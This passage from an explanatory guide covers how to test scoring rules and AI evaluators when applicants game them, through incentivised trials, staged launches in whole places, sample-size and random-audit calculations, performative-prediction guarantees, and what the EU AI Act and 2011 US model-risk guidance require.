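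Stakes can also rise after the test. An employer might score employees' answers to a set of questions to suggest training courses, and later use the scores to decide promotions. Employees who had answered candidly would then have a reason to change their answers, and the accuracy of the scores at the start would no longer reliably predict their later accuracy.

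## Tests in which people have a reason to respond

To find out how people will adapt, a developer has to give some of them a reason to. In an incentivised trial, participants earn a real reward for a good score before the score affects anyone's application. In a staged launch, the score decides real cases, but at first only in randomly chosen places or groups. Both are slower and more expensive than a held-out test, and shortcuts in their design can bias the result.

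### Designing an incentivised trial

The college in the earlier example wants to select people for a training course using an online test with a cut-off of 60. It could run a trial in which it admits every applicant, as it did when it collected its old records. It would promise a random half of them $75, the value of a place to them, for scoring at least 60, and pay the other half a fixed sum whatever they score. Because everybody takes the course, the college learns who completes it, including people with low scores. Completion is the trusted label because it is measured independently of the score and is hard to fake.

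The college should pay the $75 only after the course ends. Otherwise the money might help some people stay on the course, which would change the outcome as well as the score.

A trial like this can help separate gaming from improvement, which old records cannot do. In the old records, 400 out of 1,000 people passed the test and 460 completed the course. Suppose the unrewarded group repeats these figures, while 500 out of 1,000 people pass in the rewarded group. If 460 of the rewarded group complete the course, the extra passes probably came from gaming. If 510 do, preparing for the test probably taught people something useful. (A difference of 50 is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.)

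The table shows how common shortcuts affect the result if people mostly game the rule.

| Shortcut | Measured accuracy is likely to be |
|---|---|
| Rewards far below the real stakes | Too high |
| Participants know less about the rule than applicants will | Too high |
| Participants see a formula that applicants will never learn | Too low |
| One short round, with no feedback | Too high |
| No access to coaches, friends or chatbots | Too high |
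| Participants report the outcome themselves and can match it to their answers | Too high |

If people mostly improve, weak rewards and short trials can have the opposite effect, because they leave out some of the people who would have earned their higher scores.

The timing of the label also matters. Labels from before the trial worked for income in Nairobi, but a college that used an earlier ability test as its label would wrongly count as gaming anything people learned while preparing.

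A test can easily match the stakes of a small loan, but not those of a job or a mortgage. A developer who cannot afford realistic rewards can offer several smaller ones, such as $10, $25 and $75, and measure how quickly the response grows with the reward. Extending that trend to much larger stakes is risky, because people may switch to methods that weren't worthwhile before, such as paying somebody else to take the test.

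Participants also need time to learn, as the fish vendors in Chile did. A trial should run for several rounds, show participants their results and let them exchange advice. If accuracy falls from 86% in the first round to 83% in the second and 81% in the third, people are probably still learning, and 81% is not a forecast of accuracy in the second year.

Participants should be free to use whatever help real applicants can get, including current AI tools. A trial can also imitate a coaching company by paying advisers for each client who passes, which gives the advisers a stronger reason to study the rule closely than most individual participants have. If the developer doesn't know how much applicants will eventually learn about the rule, it can show the formula to one random group and hide it from another, as the researchers in Nairobi did. The two results give a rough range for how the rule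 will perform after deployment.

Some responses are too harmful to encourage in a test, so Björkegren and colleagues avoided rewarding characteristics that might lead to unhealthy behaviour, such as gambling. If a feature of a developer's rule might reward something dangerous, the developer has to rely on expert review for that feature or remove it.

An operator whose system is already running can measure how people respond by randomly varying the weights in its rule. In their appendix, Björkegren and colleagues explain how to estimate manipulation costs this way. The estimates depend more heavily on the model of behaviour, because the operator never sees what people do without an incentive. To consider applicants who apply only once, the researchers also kept one random rewarded week per participant and repeated the calculation many times. The average cost estimates were almost identical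 to those from the full data, although individual estimates were much noisier.

### What a trial on scattered individuals misses

Some kinds of adaptation appear only when many people in the same place face the same rule. A lender that assigns its new rule to a random 5% of applicants across the country may therefore miss them, although this is a good way to measure, for example, how a higher interest rate affects repayment.

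Coaching is more likely to be available when many people face the rule. A company that spends $20,000 developing a course and earns $50 from each client needs 400 clients to break even. It won't enter a market with 200 scattered participants, but it might open in a city where thousands of people face the rule. Advice among friends also spreads further when everybody needs it. A test that assigns the rule to individuals therefore understates gaming. If participants pass their advice to people in the comparison group who will face the rule later, that group may start adapting too, which makes the measured effect even smaller.

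Other effects work in the opposite direction. Hossain and colleagues model each person's payoff as the gain from a higher score, minus the cost of changing features and the harm from other people's changes. In one version of the model, each person's risk of an audit grows as others manipulate their features more. For example, twenty students who all claim to be top of the same class will be noticed, though a single student who falsely claims it may not be.

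A simplified case shows the size this can reach. Suppose raising a feature by d brings a gain of 2d and costs d². The audit risk costs a further 0.5d²D², where D² is the average of the squares of other people's changes. In a tiny trial, almost nobody else manipulates, so D is about 0 and the best choice is d = 1. After a full launch, everybody faces the same calculation, and the best choice satisfies

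d + 0.5d³ = 1

which gives d of about 0.77. The trial would overstate each person's manipulation by about 30%.

In another version of the model, people compete for the same resource. Hossain and colleagues mention immigration rules that favour applicants who promise to settle in thinly populated areas. If many people move there to qualify, housing becomes more expensive, even for those who intended to stay.

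Their results assume that any two people affect each other equally and that the institution knows how strong these effects are. In their examples, people make manipulation harder for one another, whereas coaching and shared advice make it easier. A developer cannot tell from the theory which effect will be larger in a particular market.

Competition for a fixed number of places causes a similar problem. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs learn a trick, most of the 50 may be hired in place of other applicants. A trial that teaches the trick to a few applicants would therefore show a large effect on who gets hired, but that effect would disappear if everybody learned the trick equally well.

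### Launching in whole places first

A staged launch can capture these effects if the operator randomly chooses which whole towns, branches or labour markets start first. The new rule decides real cases in those places, while elsewhere the old procedure continues and the new rule evaluates cases without affecting decisions. The operator collects the same kind of trusted labels everywhere and compares the new rule's accuracy between the two groups. This separates the effects of using the rule from ordinary drift if outside changes affect both groups equally.

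The operator can also apply the new rule to a larger share of people in some places than in others. If people adapt more where everyone faces the rule than where only a tenth do, coaching or shared advice may be the reason. If they adapt less, their efforts may be interfering with one another.

Each unit should be large enough that applicants mostly get advice and compete with one another inside it. Two branches on the same street are poor units because customers can visit both. Online communities are harder to separate, since a video explaining how to beat the rule can reach every town at once. If people in the comparison towns start preparing before their own launch, the difference between the groups will again understate the total response.

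The comparison also ends when the last place starts using the rule, so an operator who launches everywhere within three months can measure only about the first three months of adaptation. Keeping a few randomly chosen places on the old procedure for a year or two would reveal slower responses, but if the new rule is better, people in those places have to wait for the benefit.

### How many cases a comparison needs

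The number of cases depends on the smallest fall in accuracy that the operator wants to detect. Suppose the operator expects 80% accuracy without adaptation and wants to notice a fall to 75%. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For individually assigned people, the number needed in each group is approximately

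(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

or about 1,090. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error risks, and the middle bracket measures how much individual results vary. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 people in each group.

Assigning whole places requires more cases, because people in the same place tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 if the place makes no difference to 1 if everybody in a place has the same result. With m people per place and a correlation of ρ, the operator has to multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 people per place and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, which gives about 2,160 cases.

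| Assignment | Intraclass correlation | Cases in each arm | Places in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | – | 1,090 | – |
| Groups of 50 | 0.02 | 2,160 | 44 |
| Groups of 50 | 0.05 | 3,760 | 76 |
| Groups of 500 | 0.02 | 12,000 | 24 |

Adding cases within the same places soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.02, the operator needs at least 22 places in each arm, however many people live in them. A bank that launches in one city and compares it with another therefore has very weak evidence, even if it has a million customers in each.

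The operator can estimate the correlation from a shadow run by checking how much accuracy varies between branches. The correlation may be higher after launch, because coaching may spread in some towns and not in others. Planning for 0.05 is safer than planning for 0.02 if the operator can afford the extra places.

### Checking a random sample after launch

Once the system is in use everywhere, the operator needs trusted labels for a random sample of all applicants, including those the rule would reject. Without such a sample, many operators, such as lenders, see outcomes only for the people they accept. Fybish and Susnjak describe feedback loops in which a group shrinks in each round of data until it disappears.

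A test can get seriously worse even if its accuracy among accepted people doesn't fall. Suppose applicants to the training course misjudge what the test rewards, so 90 qualified and 10 unqualified people who would have passed now score below 60.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Old records | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 300 |
| Accepted who complete the course | 360 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
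| Rejected who would have completed it | 100 | 190 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 78% |

The college sees a 90% completion rate both times. It cannot see that overall accuracy has fallen below the required 80%, because the additional mistakes are all among people it turned away.

To find out, the college could admit a random 100 of the 700 rejected applicants. If 27 of them complete the course, the college can estimate that 27% of all rejected applicants would have done so. That gives an overall accuracy of about 78%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Admitting 400 would halve that margin.

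The college can reduce the burden by giving people different chances of selection. For example, it might admit 10% of those who scored between 50 and 59 and 2% of those who scored below 50. Each admitted person then represents 10 people in the first group or 50 in the second. Everybody needs some chance of selection, because otherwise the college learns nothing from the checks about the people it excluded.

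In lending, these checks cost money. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. If 40% default and each default costs $600, the bank loses $48,000. If each of the others pays $100 in interest, the bank earns $12,000, so the net cost is $36,000. That may be small compared with the losses from a score that has stopped working, but borrowers who default may also be harmed, through fees, collection calls and a damaged credit record. Small loans, a limit on fees and an exclusion for people who clearly cannot repay would reduce the harm. If it excludes people, the bank must state that its result does not cover them.

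Some evaluators can be checked without accepting anyone or anything at random. A benefits agency can visit a random sample of homes, and a journal can send a random sample of papers to experts who don't know the AI's score. An employer can pay rejected applicants to complete a day of realistic work, although this shows less about them than a year in the job would. Tax authorities already conduct random audits, but these burden honest taxpayers too.

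The operator should draw the sample centrally, after staff have submitted their data. If loan officers like those at the European bank knew in advance which files someone would check, they could report honestly on only those files.

### Statistical guarantees and what they assume

Recent research gives mathematical guarantees for systems that change the data they receive. Most of these guarantees require an estimate of, or an upper limit on, how strongly people respond, and records from before launch cannot provide either.

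Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose loosening a cut-off in small steps. In their credit example, the lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is low enough and sends everyone else to a human reviewer. The lender starts by approving nobody automatically. Before each step, it estimates the error at the looser cut-off, then adds a margin for sampling error and an allowance for people's response to the change. It takes the step only if the total is below its limit.

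Suppose the limit on error is 30%, the estimated error is 15% and the sampling margin is 3 percentage points. This leaves 12 points for any error that people's response adds. If the lender assumes that moving the cut-off by 0.01 can add at most 1.5 points of error, it can move the cut-off by up to 0.08. The error then stays below the limit at every step with a high probability, which the lender sets in advance.

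The guarantee fails if the assumed ceiling of 1.5 is too low. The researchers suggest choosing the ceiling from knowledge of the field. They tested the method on real credit records with simulated gaming, so they could check the ceiling against a response they had programmed. A real lender would need a trial or an earlier launch to check it. To estimate the error of a looser cut-off, the lender would also have to collect outcomes for applicants whom the current cut-off would reject.

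*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictions that come as a set of possible outcomes. For a loan, the set can be "repay", "default" or both. The set should contain the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time. Always predicting both outcomes meets this target but is useless.

The result depends on a number L, which limits how much the probability of any event can change when the rule changes by a given amount. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the target and useful sets in every situation the assumptions allow. If L is below 1, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

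The factor grows because errors feed back through retraining. In the earlier example, where the stable rule is μ/(1 − ε), an error of 0.01 in μ becomes an error of 0.014 in the stable rule if ε is 0.3, and 0.1 if ε is 0.9. Halving a sampling error takes four times as many cases, so offsetting a tenfold magnification takes a hundred times as many.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also show how to calculate L for a simple lender. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 1 and receiving a loan changes a person's chance of repaying by 0.2. If no score interval of width 0.01 contains more than 3% of applicants, L is at most 0.2 × (0.03 / 0.01) = 0.6, so the lender needs about six times as many cases as usual. They recommend estimating L from pilot deployments. If L is too high, more data will not solve the problem, so they advise limiting how strongly predictions change decisions.

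The guarantee applies only once retraining has brought the rule close to a stable one, so it doesn't cover the first month after launch. It also holds only on average over the population, so the sets could be right 95% of the time for one group and 70% for another. In a test on credit data with simulated manipulation, sets based on old records fell well below the 90% target, while the new method stayed close to it. It did so by giving much wider ranges when manipulation was strong, which makes the predictions less useful.

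An operator who retrains repeatedly also has to allow for errors from earlier rounds, because each sampling error changes the next rule, which changes the next set of data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide confidence regions that include this inherited error. Suppose 90% of each round's error carries over into the next. After many rounds, a nominal 95% interval that accounts only for the latest sample's error will contain the right value about 61% of the time. If only 30% carries over, the correction hardly matters, because the uncorrected interval will contain the right value about 94% of the time.

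Their method makes small deliberate changes to the rule and estimates how the data change as a result. It assumes that every round has many cases, that people respond weakly enough for retraining to settle, and that the data change smoothly with the rule. The last assumption is doubtful for a published cut-off, because many people may end up exactly at it.

Rodemann and colleagues rely on the share of people in a pilot whose data changed, rather than assuming a particular form of response. They illustrate this with records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had a change in at least one recorded feature. The researchers calculate with 95% confidence that if a rule were retrained on these changed records, its average error among job seekers who had not responded would be at most 0.3 higher than its error on the records.

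That is a weak guarantee, since predicting a 50% chance for everyone would produce an error of about 0.69 on the same scale. Only 0.01 of the 0.3 comes from the limited sample, and the other 0.29 comes from the possible effects of the response, so collecting more records would barely help. If the wider population responds too, the operator needs a further calculation, which assumes that the share of people who respond in the pilot is a fair guide to the share elsewhere. That assumption would fail if the pilot were limited to enthusiastic volunteers.

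*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives comparable limits for yes-or-no decisions. In one example, about traffic, the complexity of the rule matters less than it would if no one responded, so adaptation does not make every part of the learning problem harder.

### When a test result should expire

A developer should report the conditions of a trial along with its result. For example, the college could state that its test was 82% accurate among applicants who had four weeks to prepare, could use chatbots and had $75 at stake. Someone who uses the same test for a scholarship worth $5,000 can see that the result doesn't cover this use.

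The report also needs an expiry date, because people's response can grow even if the rule stays the same. If accuracy was still falling at the end of a six-month trial, it makes little sense to treat the result as valid for three years. The operator might set the expiry date one year after launch and extend it if random checks show little change.

Some events should trigger a retest earlier:

- the operator retrains the rule or changes a cut-off;
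- the reward for a good score rises, or the score starts to affect another decision;
- the formula becomes public, or a company starts to sell advice on beating it;
- an unusual number of people score just above the cut-off;
- accuracy in random checks falls below the required level.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an operator tests for a fall every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.4% level each month brings this below 5%, but the operator then needs more cases to detect a real fall. Outcomes such as loan defaults also take months or years to appear. An early sign, such as a missed first payment, can prompt the operator to look more closely while it waits for the outcome.

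### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act classifies many evaluators as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The main requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved this date to 2 December 2027 and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's press release on the amendments, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions.

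Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before launch against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Providers must also consider risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A regulator could argue that such misuse includes gaming by applicants, but the article does not specifically require an experiment in which people can gain from a better score.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement doesn't cover systems that stay fixed, even though people can adapt to them just as easily. The article also requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Hidden text in a résumé might count as such an attack, but a course that coaches people on what to say probably would not.

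Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before launch, in most cases only with participants' informed consent. Providers must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These protections are sensible, but participants who know that a bad result can be reversed may try less hard to avoid one. A test can also miss slow adaptation, because it normally lasts at most six months, with a possible extension of another six.

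Once a system has launched, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Random checks with trusted labels would be a good way to do this, but the article does not prescribe them. A provider could collect a lot of data on accepted applicants and still miss a problem like the one at the college.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued influential guidance to banks on model risk. It asked banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes, including through back-tests on periods that the developers had not used to build it. It also asked them to check whether changes in products, customers or markets meant the model needed adjusting, and to review each model at least once a year. Supervisors can revise such guidance,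 so the version in force may differ.

Neither the 2011 guidance nor the AI Act explicitly requires a test of how people adapt, so an operator can meet its formal testing duties with evidence from people who had no reason to respond. A bank could have followed the 2011 guidance closely without testing how applicants or loan officers would respond to a new score. Monitoring or a review of cases in which staff overrode the model might reveal the response later. But officers who change an applicant's recorded debts don't need to override the model, so a review of overrides could miss them.
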